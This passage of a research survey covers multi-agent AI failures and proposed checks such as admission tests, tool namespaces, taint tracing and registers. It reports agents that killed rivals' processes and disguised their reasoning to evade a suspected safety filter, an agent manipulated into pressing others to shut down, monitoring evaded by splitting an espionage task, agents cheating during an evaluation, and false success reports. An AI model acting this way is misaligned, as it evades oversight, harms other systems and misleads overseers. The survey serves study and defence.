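Agents with a shared goal can also do worse as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents had to sacrifice one goal, and the researchers measured how many cases the finished program caught.

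A single agent caught more than a team of one manager and eight programmers running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two other Claude models. A model's gap on this task didn't predict its gap on a second one, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

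On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Across all models, single agents led by 24.1 points, which fell to 3.9 after accounting for these three behaviours. This explanation worked less well for the recommender.

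The table shows how much some changes improved the average team's score on the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 points |
| One programmer in charge of safety | 26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 points |

The safety lead could change any file in the project. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender task, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

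This can happen even if no part of the sepsis program interferes with another. The fault is a missing action, as when no rule arms the burglar alarm, so comparing what each pair of agents changes would not find it. Somebody could still find it before the run by checking whether any agent is assigned to test the finished program.

### From copies of one model to mixed fleets

Most of these experiments used groups of agents running the same model. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes, but still to behave more alike than people would. Experiments on copies of one model can show that a failure is possible, and often why it happens, but the failure rate they measure may not apply to a mixed group.

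Mixing models could help when agents need to spread out. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, Haiku always chose server A, while Gemini chose server B 68% of the time. If six of the nine agents with jobs left had run Haiku and three had run Gemini, and each model had kept choosing as before, they would have completed about 7.7 jobs on average, more than a group running either model alone.

Mixing different models can hurt when agents need to agree. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. The first player can turn on a light as a signal, but the players haven't agreed on what it means. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, each treating its own choice as the natural one. Gemini could have guaranteed them 5 points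 by paying to show GPT-5.2 the animal, but instead they lost 10 for a wrong guess.

Those models are about a year old, and newer ones have done much better on a related problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. On one layout of a cooking game, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with copies of themselves and 196 with programs from separate runs. Programs written by models from different developers also worked well together. But all the players shared one score, and the models could test and revise their programs before the game, whereas the agents in the migration experiment had conflicting goals and had to improvise.

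A group of agents built on different models may also be less varied than it looks. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that combining models from different makers didn't remove their shared blind spots in writing code, screening job applicants or reviewing papers. In a social simulation in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), at least 92% of the agents from each of three model families (Claude, Llama and Nova) were the same cooperative type, whereas groups of people are more varied.

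Models do differ in other habits, and mixing them can help one more than another. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely saved its half of the arithmetic problem, but it read and used the other half whenever the researchers had put it in the store. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved its half in every valid run. Abrahamsson and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, but in a mixed pair Gemini could probably solve the problem using Haiku's half, while Haiku usually wouldn't find Gemini's.

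The migration results are especially hard to extend to groups that mix models, because a truce requires every agent to agree, while one agent can be enough to end the conflict by force. If two copies of Mythos 5 shared the backend with one copy of Opus 4.6, the result might depend mostly on Opus, so averaging the two models' truce rates would probably overestimate the group's rate.

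## What has been observed in deployed agents and their tools

The experiments described so far show what agents do when researchers set up interactions between them. There is less evidence from deployed agents, and much of it comes from people who were looking for something else.

### A workspace shared by accident

Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 internally before releasing it in June 2026, and automatically monitored most of that internal traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that this monitoring found one "multiagent turf war". Agents running Mythos 5 had mathematics problems to solve independently, but a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same directory, where they shared files, utility programs and a rate limit, which caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time.

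Many of these agents killed the processes (running programs) of the agents they shared resources with, and tried to stop their own from being killed. They sometimes gave new processes disguised names, launched decoys, or left scripts running in the background to kill duplicates. They also sometimes adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary", because they had wrongly concluded that a safety filter was killing processes when it found certain keywords in their reasoning.

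The overlap was an ordinary shared directory. Listing what each running agent could reach would have revealed it at once, but reading the intended configuration would not, because nobody had meant the agents to share anything. The rate limit, like the household circuit breaker, constrains all the agents but probably appears in none of their instructions. The agents also interfered with things outside any footprint based on their tasks, as happened in Anthropic's laboratory experiment with three conflicting migrations.

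Unlike a smart-home rule, which forms no explanation when its command fails, these agents mistakenly blamed a safety filter and acted on that belief. Their explanations left out the other agents, so anyone who relied on them to reconstruct the incident would have looked for a filter.

Nobody staged this case, so it is better evidence than an experiment would be that such clashes can arise by themselves. But the monitored traffic included both test runs and everyday work, and Anthropic doesn't specify which of these the case came from. The monitoring also targeted misbehaviour, so it would probably miss a clash in which every agent behaved well, such as the one that left a canary deployment on a bad image.

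### Tools that get in each other's way

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to any compatible agent. A user might connect one server for web search and another for managing a calendar, often from developers who work independently of each other. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make the whole system less effective when they are present together. This can cause extra steps, higher costs, poor recovery from errors or failed tasks. The term is broader than action conflicts and chains, because two tools can interfere in this way even if neither changes anything.

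Microsoft's researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry that listed more than 7,000, and hand-picked popular ones from Docker's registry. They launched each server and discarded any that were empty, failed to start or duplicated another, which left 1,470. A program listed every server's tools, and a language model then tried to call each tool at least once.

Of the 12,643 tools in the catalogue, 775 (about 6%) shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. An agent connected to two of these servers can't tell their search tools apart by name. Some software guards against this. Claude Code adds a prefix to each tool's name, and OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error. Without such precautions, confusing two search tools would probably just return the wrong results. But "send_message" appeared on nine servers and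 "execute_command" on eight, and confusing those tools could send a message to the wrong people or run a command on the wrong machine.

A name collision matters only if one agent uses both servers. Of the roughly 1.08 million possible pairs among 1,470 servers, 496 pairs, or about one in 2,200, share the tool name "search". But people don't choose servers at random, and somebody building a research agent may well connect several that search. The scans of smart-home apps had the same weakness, since they didn't show which apps people use together.

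Tools can also interfere through the agent's context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Every server adds descriptions of its tools to it, and every call adds its output. Most tools in the survey returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than the 400,000 that GPT-5 could hold. A single call to that tool could displace everything the agent had learned from other tools. Adding up typical outputs would give some warning, as it does with electrical loads.

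Microsoft's main example is a code repository used by Magentic-One, a team it built with separate agents for browsing the web, running terminal commands, writing code and reading files. If a developer adds an agent that uses GitHub's MCP server, the team can reach the same repository through the browser, the terminal and the MCP server, and its agents can form different views of the repository's state. If one agent switches to another branch in the browser, the terminal stays on the old branch. An agent that relies on the report of that switch could then commit its work to the wrong branch. The MCP server may also have permission to make changes that the browser can't.

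The mistake here is assuming that something is shared when it isn't. HomeGuard avoided this mistake with household devices by collecting their identifiers. A footprint check that listed only "current branch" for both agents would report an overlap between two separate settings and miss the real danger, which is that one agent relies on the other's setting.

This example is hypothetical, and the survey measured conditions for interference, not harm. Nobody connected an agent to two colliding servers to see what happened. Many popular servers also require a login, so the researchers could list those servers' tools but often couldn't test them. The counts are more than a year old. Servers can change their tools at any time, so a check made when someone connects a server can go out of date, as a check on a SmartApp could.

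### Six agents and twenty researchers

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six continuously running agents fail (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model long-term memory, scheduled jobs and access to messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an almost unrestricted command line. The agents had email accounts and communicated with people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. Four ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6.

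The paper presents eleven cases, most of which involve a person misleading one agent. In one, a stranger obtained a list of 124 emails by inventing an urgent deadline. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, since one counterexample is enough to prove a weakness. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. The cases therefore show what can happen to real software with real accounts under unusual pressure.

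In one case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, so that whenever one posted a message, the other would reply with its thoughts and a further question. These instructions set up loop triggering, which anyone who read them both could predict. Two fixed rules would have continued until somebody intervened, but the agents exchanged messages for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol, and then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going.

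That account corrects an earlier version of *Agents of Chaos*, which reported that the exchange had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The incident that inspired the test was also misread at first. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their alarmed owner took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even the people running the system, who had full access to its logs, had trouble telling a loop between agents from a conversation that included a human.

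Other loops involved only one agent. When a researcher asked Ash to write a timestamp in a file and also watch the file for changes, Ash started two background scripts, neither of which would ever stop, and reported that the setup was complete. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, though nobody was attacking it. The instruction lacked a condition, and the researchers eventually fixed this by limiting replies to unread messages, much as a resident might repair a faulty smart-home rule.

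Another chain could not have been found by inspecting the agents' configurations. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied with every such instruction after the researcher reworded it. It sent a manipulative email to Flux, and it gave another agent the link without being told to. The chain ran from the document to Ash and then to the other agents. An analyst graphing the agents at startup would have had no reason to include the document, because Ash acquired the link while running.

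Separate virtual machines kept these agents from overwriting one another's files but did not prevent chains of actions triggered by messages. Because this design made action conflicts unlikely, the study is more informative about chains than about conflicts.

### Failures inside one designed team

Two larger collections of failures come from teams of agents built to work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, gathered 1,642 records of such teams attempting coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 records closely and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model whose labels agreed well with the experts' on a sample then labelled the whole collection.

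The 14 kinds fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The most common design flaw, needless repetition of steps, had a prevalence of 15.7%. In one record, an agent that operated a phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it on to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the team kept failing to log in.

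Across seven systems, the teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. These figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform, since the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind today's. The tasks also came from benchmarks rather than customers' work.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, got closer to everyday use by studying 22,848 closed issues from 21 popular GitHub projects. They used a language model to pick out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents, then cut these to 944 by hand. The largest category, at 22.0%, was orchestration and execution, meaning problems in running agents in the right order and passing work between them. Memory and shared state came next, at 14.7%. Another 13.2% were requests for new features rather than reports of failures.

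Several of the complaints match familiar patterns:

- In one system, parallel tasks repeated in a loop, and the agent that should have combined their results never ran.
- In another, agents working in parallel updated a shared record, and some of their contributions disappeared. This is the lost update that databases prevent.
- A user of a third system asked why one agent could use tools that belonged to another. The tools had become available to the whole group, so a graph based on each agent's assigned tools would have been wrong.

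Rehman and colleagues conclude that most of the orchestration problems came from weak coordination rather than the limits of individual agents. But they had already removed reports that concerned only one agent, which made this result likely. The size of the final set is also uncertain. In a random sample of 500 issues, two of the researchers judged 102 to be genuine multi-agent problems. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 4,700, five times as many as they kept.

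Both studies describe teams whose designer can change how the members work together. In ChatDev, a simulated software company that Cemri and colleagues examined, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. When two companies' agents clash over a shared account, there may be nobody with the authority to make such a change, and neither company's design documents would mention the other's agent.

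### Agents that nobody designed to work together

Records of clashes between independently deployed agents are much rarer. The Mythos 5 case counts as one because each agent was meant to work alone, even though a single company launched them all. Another, in Rehman and colleagues' collection, comes from a user of Claude-flow, which runs groups of agents called swarms. The user reported that the swarm kept timing out because it competed for resources with Claude Code sessions that were already active. Each product worked, and the problem came from running them together. The report is labelled "resource limitation", which also covers ordinary time limits, so anyone counting clashes between separate products would have to read the reports one by one.

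Another example arose by chance during Shapira and colleagues' trial. After a researcher asked Ash to delete a secret, Ash wrote about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that an unrelated agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Neither agent's owner had arranged this contact, and nothing came of it. But the second agent had acted on a public post, which is how a chain between two strangers' agents would begin.

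Agents can also be linked in ways that nobody declared. Anderson recounts that in 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately coordinated through infrastructure they shared.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, argue that earlier studies of failure had assumed a single organiser, a shared workspace or a single client. They examined more than 2,500 runs, in the laboratory rather than the field, in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and kept its files private. The agents could not collide over files because they shared none, but the runs produced failures that depend on this separation. For example, an agent preparing a legal document stated that an expert's report had not been provided, when another agent held the report and nobody had asked for it. In another run, an agent claimed that it couldn't reach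 the web because its browser was disabled, although it could have fetched pages with a script.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A false statement could therefore spread through the group without any agent changing a shared file. Comparing what agents write to shared files would not reveal this, but a graph of which agents can send messages to which others would show where the statement could travel.

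### Why there is no base rate

The base rate of harmful clashes is their number divided by the number of occasions on which agents could have clashed. None of this evidence includes the second number. Anthropic reports some kinds of misbehaviour as a share of all monitored responses, and calls turf wars very rare. But most of those responses probably came from agents that weren't sharing a workspace with strangers. Suppose a company runs a million agents, 100 of them end up sharing a workspace by mistake, and 60 of those 100 sabotage each other. Then only 0.006% of all the agents commit sabotage, but 60% of those sharing a workspace do. Anthropic's account is consistent with either a high or a low rate among agents that share a workspace, since "many" of the agents in its one case took part.

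The first number is also hard to obtain, because reports of failures rarely record which other agents were present. Rehman and colleagues extracted the problem, cause and solution from each issue, but had no separate entry for other agents on the same system. Cemri and colleagues' records follow one team at a time, so if an outside agent changed the team's files, the records would show only that the files had changed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working deployments, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. Any of these could involve one agent or two. For example, an agent may keep retrying because a service is down or because another agent deletes its work, and both cases can be recorded as an endless retry.

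Better descriptions from the agents wouldn't be enough. The Mythos 5 agents blamed a filter, and the two agents in the Kubernetes run both reported success. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an outsider couldn't tell an honest mistake about a missing document from a deliberate lie without logs of what each agent's system had contained. When agents belong to different organisations, different organisations hold those logs.

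Tests before release don't provide the missing figure either. Anderson notes that developers' system cards contain almost no evaluations of several agents together. Even thorough tests of this kind would measure only how agents behave when they meet, and the figure depends equally on how often they meet. Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, but that count doesn't show how many can reach the same files, accounts or services, or how many have already damaged each other's work without anyone noticing.

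## Proposals for checking agents before and during deployment

When a resident installs a new app, HomeGuard compares the app's rules with those already in the house. A company could likewise compare each new AI agent with its existing ones before giving the new agent access to anything.

### An admission check for agents

Suppose the company with three agents on its cloud account wants to add a fourth, which speeds up the website by adjusting the servers' settings. The new agent would read logs, and both read and change servers. The footprint test gives new arrows in both directions between the new agent and the cost agent, and between the new agent and the reliability agent, but none between the new agent and the compliance agent. A check that also follows chains, however, would show that a ticket from the compliance agent can lead the reliability agent to replace a server, which would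 erase the new agent's settings. The company could prevent this by storing the settings somewhere else.

The comparison is cheap, since a company with 100 agents needs only 100 comparisons to admit another. Collecting the information to compare is harder.

The company needs an inventory of every agent that can reach the same systems, and its purchasing records would omit many of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms including marketplaces and insurers for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, and found that few of them connect agents on purpose. But employees' agents can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and suppliers are adding agents to everyday office software. A customer may also send an agent to a service that the company built for people. A list of running agents would include more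 of these than a list of approved ones. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identifier and linking it to a named person who is responsible for it.

Each agent also needs a declared list of what it reads and changes, and the company needs a rule for agents whose effects are unknown. It could refuse any agent with a command line, or assume that such an agent may change everything its permissions allow, which would produce a warning about almost every pair of agents. As a compromise, it could block undeclared changes but only log undeclared reads. The agent could then investigate freely, but the check would miss some cases where an agent relies on out-of-date data.

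An agent can gain new connections after the company approves it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs, a security company, planted instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then answered an attacker's bot through that connection. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents connect only to services on an approved list, even when other parties supply different web addresses.

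HomeGuard repeats its comparison when a resident changes an app's settings. An agent would need a new check whenever its model, prompt or tools change. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, treats an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as effectively a different agent. Some changes come from outside the company. Of the 1,470 tool servers in Microsoft's survey, only 226 declared that their list of tools might change, though any server can change its list at any time. If each of 100 agents changes once a month and must be compared with the other 99, the company needs 9,900 comparisons a month. A program can easily compare that many lists, but nobody could run that many realistic tests.

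Permissions can also change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that the limit should be $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. No admission check could prevent this stale read of the agent's own authority. Reid and colleagues propose checking authority again before each important action.

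Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, and Reid and colleagues report that many agents remain experiments because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't list. They raise the possibility of approving an agent's plans instead of the agent. A plan is more like the text of a smart-home rule than a job description is, so a program could compare plans more precisely. But agents don't always keep to their plans. Nikolaev found that coding agents tried to edit code their declarations didn't cover.

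### What tool makers could publish

Microsoft recommends adding formal namespaces to MCP, the standard through which many agents get their tools. A namespace adds a prefix to each tool's name, so that an agent could distinguish "web/search" from "calendar/search". Prefixes could also sort tools into categories, so that an agent could choose a category before a tool, without loading every tool's description into its context. This would help because models tend to choose less accurately from long lists. At the time of the survey, OpenAI suggested offering a model fewer than 20 tools at once, and the largest server had 256 tools.

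Namespaces solve only the problem of identical names. Two tools with different names can still change the same thing. For example, a GitHub server and a terminal command can both delete the same branch.

Microsoft also wants developers to publish a card for each server, giving the typical length and delay of its responses, the models they tested it with, and any known incompatibilities. Developers can list only incompatibilities that somebody has noticed, and the servers in the survey form more than a million pairs, so Microsoft suggests that marketplaces look for problems across their whole catalogues. The cards would be more useful for an admission check if they also listed what each tool reads and changes, which the proposal doesn't mention.

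Somebody would still have to test whether the descriptions are true. The survey collected 5,983 tool results that weren't marked as errors, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them (59%) as describing an error in their text. Software that relied on the marking would count those calls as successes. Microsoft has released its survey program, MCP Interviewer, so that users can test a server before connecting it. It can measure a tool's output, but it examines one server at a time and so can't measure how two servers affect each other.

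### Following data through a plan

Some combinations are dangerous because of what passes between the tools. An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to email suppliers, but it should not email the records to a supplier. One control in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, plan-as-code, deals with this by having the agent write a script instead of handling the data itself. A special interpreter then runs the script and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose the script has three steps:

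1. Read the customer's record.
2. Summarise the record.
3. Send the summary to the supplier.

The interpreter labels the record as customer data, gives the summary the same label, and blocks the third step because the supplier may not receive customer data. The script also lists the agent's steps in advance, as a household rule does, so a program could check it for the forbidden flow before any step runs. But an agent that needs to change its plan after seeing the data has to write another script.

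Taint tracing applies the same idea to a group of agents. Each piece of data or instruction carries a tag showing its origin as it passes from agent to agent. A language model can mix everything it has read into one sentence, so a cautious system has to give each output the tags of all the model's inputs. After a few handoffs, nearly everything may carry a restricted tag, which is a common drawback of over-approximation.

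Reid and colleagues list both controls but don't measure how many leaks the controls stop. They cite evidence that instructions alone are inadequate. In work by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summarising tasks, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

Tracking data would not reveal every dangerous combination. In the earlier case of the exposed customer database, no data passes between the two actions, so a check would need joint requirements like Spera's to catch it.

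### Testing agents that one organisation controls

An organisation that controls all its agents can run them together before deployment. A 2025 report by Reid and colleagues sets out a method for this that starts with six ways a group of agents can fail. The report uses invented examples.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecaster misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials and book trucks to match |
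| Communication failure | One agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable", and another tells the public that power is back, causing a surge and a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud checkers built on one model all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents adopts the first strong opinion and drops the alternatives |
| Deficient theory of mind | A stock agent wrongly assumes that prices will stay the same |
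| Mixed motives | One agent tries to keep shelves full while another tries to keep stock low |

The fifth example concerns a retailer with three agents, which forecast sales, order stock and set prices. The forecasting agent detects a craze for old games consoles, predicts a 300% surge in demand, and sends the forecast to the other two. The stock agent orders enough to meet the demand expected at current prices. Meanwhile, the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Suppose the shop normally sells 1,000 consoles a month at $100. The stock agent orders 4,000, and the price rises to $350. If only 500 people will pay that, 3,500 consoles stay in the warehouse.

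Pairwise analysis could find this conflict because the stock agent relies on a price that the pricing agent changes, so their footprints overlap. A table of effects like HomeGuard's would also reveal a goal conflict if someone had entered the fact that higher prices reduce sales. Making the agents take turns would help if the pricing agent went first, because the stock agent could then order for the new price. Otherwise, the pricing agent might still raise the price after the stock agent's turn and ruin the plan.

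Reid and colleagues propose that, before each action in a simulation, every agent write a one-sentence prediction of what the others will do. Testers then compare the predictions with what happens. This test would make no sense for fixed rules, which don't make predictions. In their illustration, the stock agent wrongly expects the pricing agent to cut prices. Finding that mistake in a simulation would warn the retailer before it bought any consoles. But asking for predictions may prompt an agent to think about the others when it otherwise wouldn't, so the test could make the group look better coordinated than it is.

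The sixth example shows a conflict that escalates. The stocking agent, which is responsible for keeping shelves full, orders three months of spare stock, and the cash agent, which is responsible for cash, delays the orders. The stocking agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stocking agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, and its stock swings between too much and too little. Anyone comparing the two agents' goals could predict a conflict over stock, but probably not the $9,999 orders. Reid and colleagues would simulate several months of purchasing and look for a rising number of split and "critical" orders.

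They recommend testing in four stages:

1. Simulations put the agents in simplified situations that require coordination or trade-offs.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but keep the agents away from real systems.
3. A pilot uses real systems on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

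Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before, and any discrepancy needs investigating before the agents move to the next stage. The pilot has its own weakness, because the people supervising it may fix coordination problems that would reappear once they left.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. If agents clash in 0.5% of simulations and the factor is 10, the organisation should plan for 5%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and the method does not help with failures that never appear in simulation, because any multiple of zero is zero. Even 300 runs without a failure are weak evidence, since a failure with a 1% chance per run would not appear in about 5% of 300-run tests. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as disabling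 a tool or adding a malfunctioning agent.

They describe the method as a starting point. Companies rarely publish their agents' failures, so the report draws mainly on laboratory studies and reasoning.

### Registers, licences and monitoring across owners

If the agents that set prices and order stock belong to different companies, neither company can run the other's agent in a simulation. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) are especially concerned with systems that have no information about each other, or whose owners don't know what else is running. They propose registering systems, licensing their deployment and monitoring them across owners.

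The two Amazon sellers whose programs drove up the price of a book show what each measure might add. Each seller could have learned from a register that the other also used a pricing program. A licence could have required a maximum price, and a monitor could have detected the price rising by about 27% a round. But either seller could have set a maximum without these measures, and a limit of $1,000 would have stopped the rise after about 14 rounds, whatever the other program did. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* accordingly gives developers much of the responsibility for detecting and damping such interactions.

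Existing registers contain much less than an admission check would need. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis of China and the UK* (2026) describes the UK's entries for central government systems as self-reported and unverified. It argues that registers are still useful because many poor entries can together reveal patterns, such as how fast and where a technology is spreading. Those patterns might help a regulator identify markets where many agents meet, but they wouldn't show whether two particular agents will clash. The paper also notes that Europe has no register of private companies' AI systems, although the EU's AI Act will require registration of some high-risk ones.

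A register also has to define what belongs in it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) warns that a definition of AI that leaves out rule-based automation would exclude some risky systems from the register. Such a definition might well omit the two book-pricing formulas and a fixed rule that conflicts with an AI agent. Early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

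*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a much stricter register. Each agent's entry would set a ceiling on its permissions, and software would refuse interactions with any agent whose credentials were invalid. Withdrawing an agent's authority would also withdraw any authority it had passed on. Like a smart-home safety policy, the system could block only harmful outcomes that somebody had named in advance. In other cases, it would monitor for unusual behaviour.

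Monitoring agents that belong to different owners requires records from all the owners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that platforms log agents' messages, their actions, and what they read from and write to memory. One company's logs may show no problem even when there is one in the market as a whole. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, though the algorithms had no channel for communicating. The sellers benefited and so had little reason to report the increase, which is why Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's rules to make monitoring compulsory.

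They also recommend automatic pauses, like those on stock exchanges, when many agents act alike, and delays before transactions take effect. For shared resources, the threshold for a pause should be secret so that agents can't stay just below it, as the stock agent did with its $9,999 orders. If companies agree to it, they can test their agents in a shared sandbox. Otherwise, a company can build stand-ins for the others' agents, but the results will depend on its guesses about how those agents behave.

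### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem these checks address. Some treat interference mainly as concurrency, a problem that database engineers have studied for decades. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on this view, and Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like communication problems are timing problems. Others, including Anderson, hold that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. Anderson quotes the warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups may develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

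The concurrency view explains lost updates, stale reads and the canary that kept a bad image. Its strength is a clear standard, serializability, and engineers can prove that a protocol meets it. But serializability does not rule out any harm that would also occur if the agents took turns.

Reid and colleagues describe such a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, the second agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. No agent overwrote another's work or relied on an outdated value, and taking turns would not have helped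 because the file was misleading from the start.

In Anderson's clearest example, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harm once it was divided among subtasks. The attack did not require any agents to conflict, so a concurrency protocol would have had no conflict to correct.

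Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown, without being corrigible as a group. In a constructed example, two agents each stop when told to, but each must also restart the other if it stops. An operator who shuts them down one at a time will never have both off at once.

That group is unsafe although each member is safe, but anyone who reads both instructions can see the loop. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components because it arises through their interaction. The interaction between the burglar's heater and window meets that definition, yet HomeGuard can find it because it examines both rules together with facts about the house. So a check on the whole group may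 predict the harm even if safe parts don't guarantee a safe group.

The second view is less specific about which groups will fail. Reid and colleagues sensibly conclude that organisations must test the whole system, but they offer no equivalent of a serial order for judging the result. Evidence from real incidents is also hard to interpret. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals. The agents also probably found the hidden message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have made their behaviour worse, but it isn't clear that they were safe beforehand. Anderson also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas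 between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

Rerunning the same agents one after another can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. The canary would then get the correct image, but the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment would still need somebody to decide which language the backend should use.
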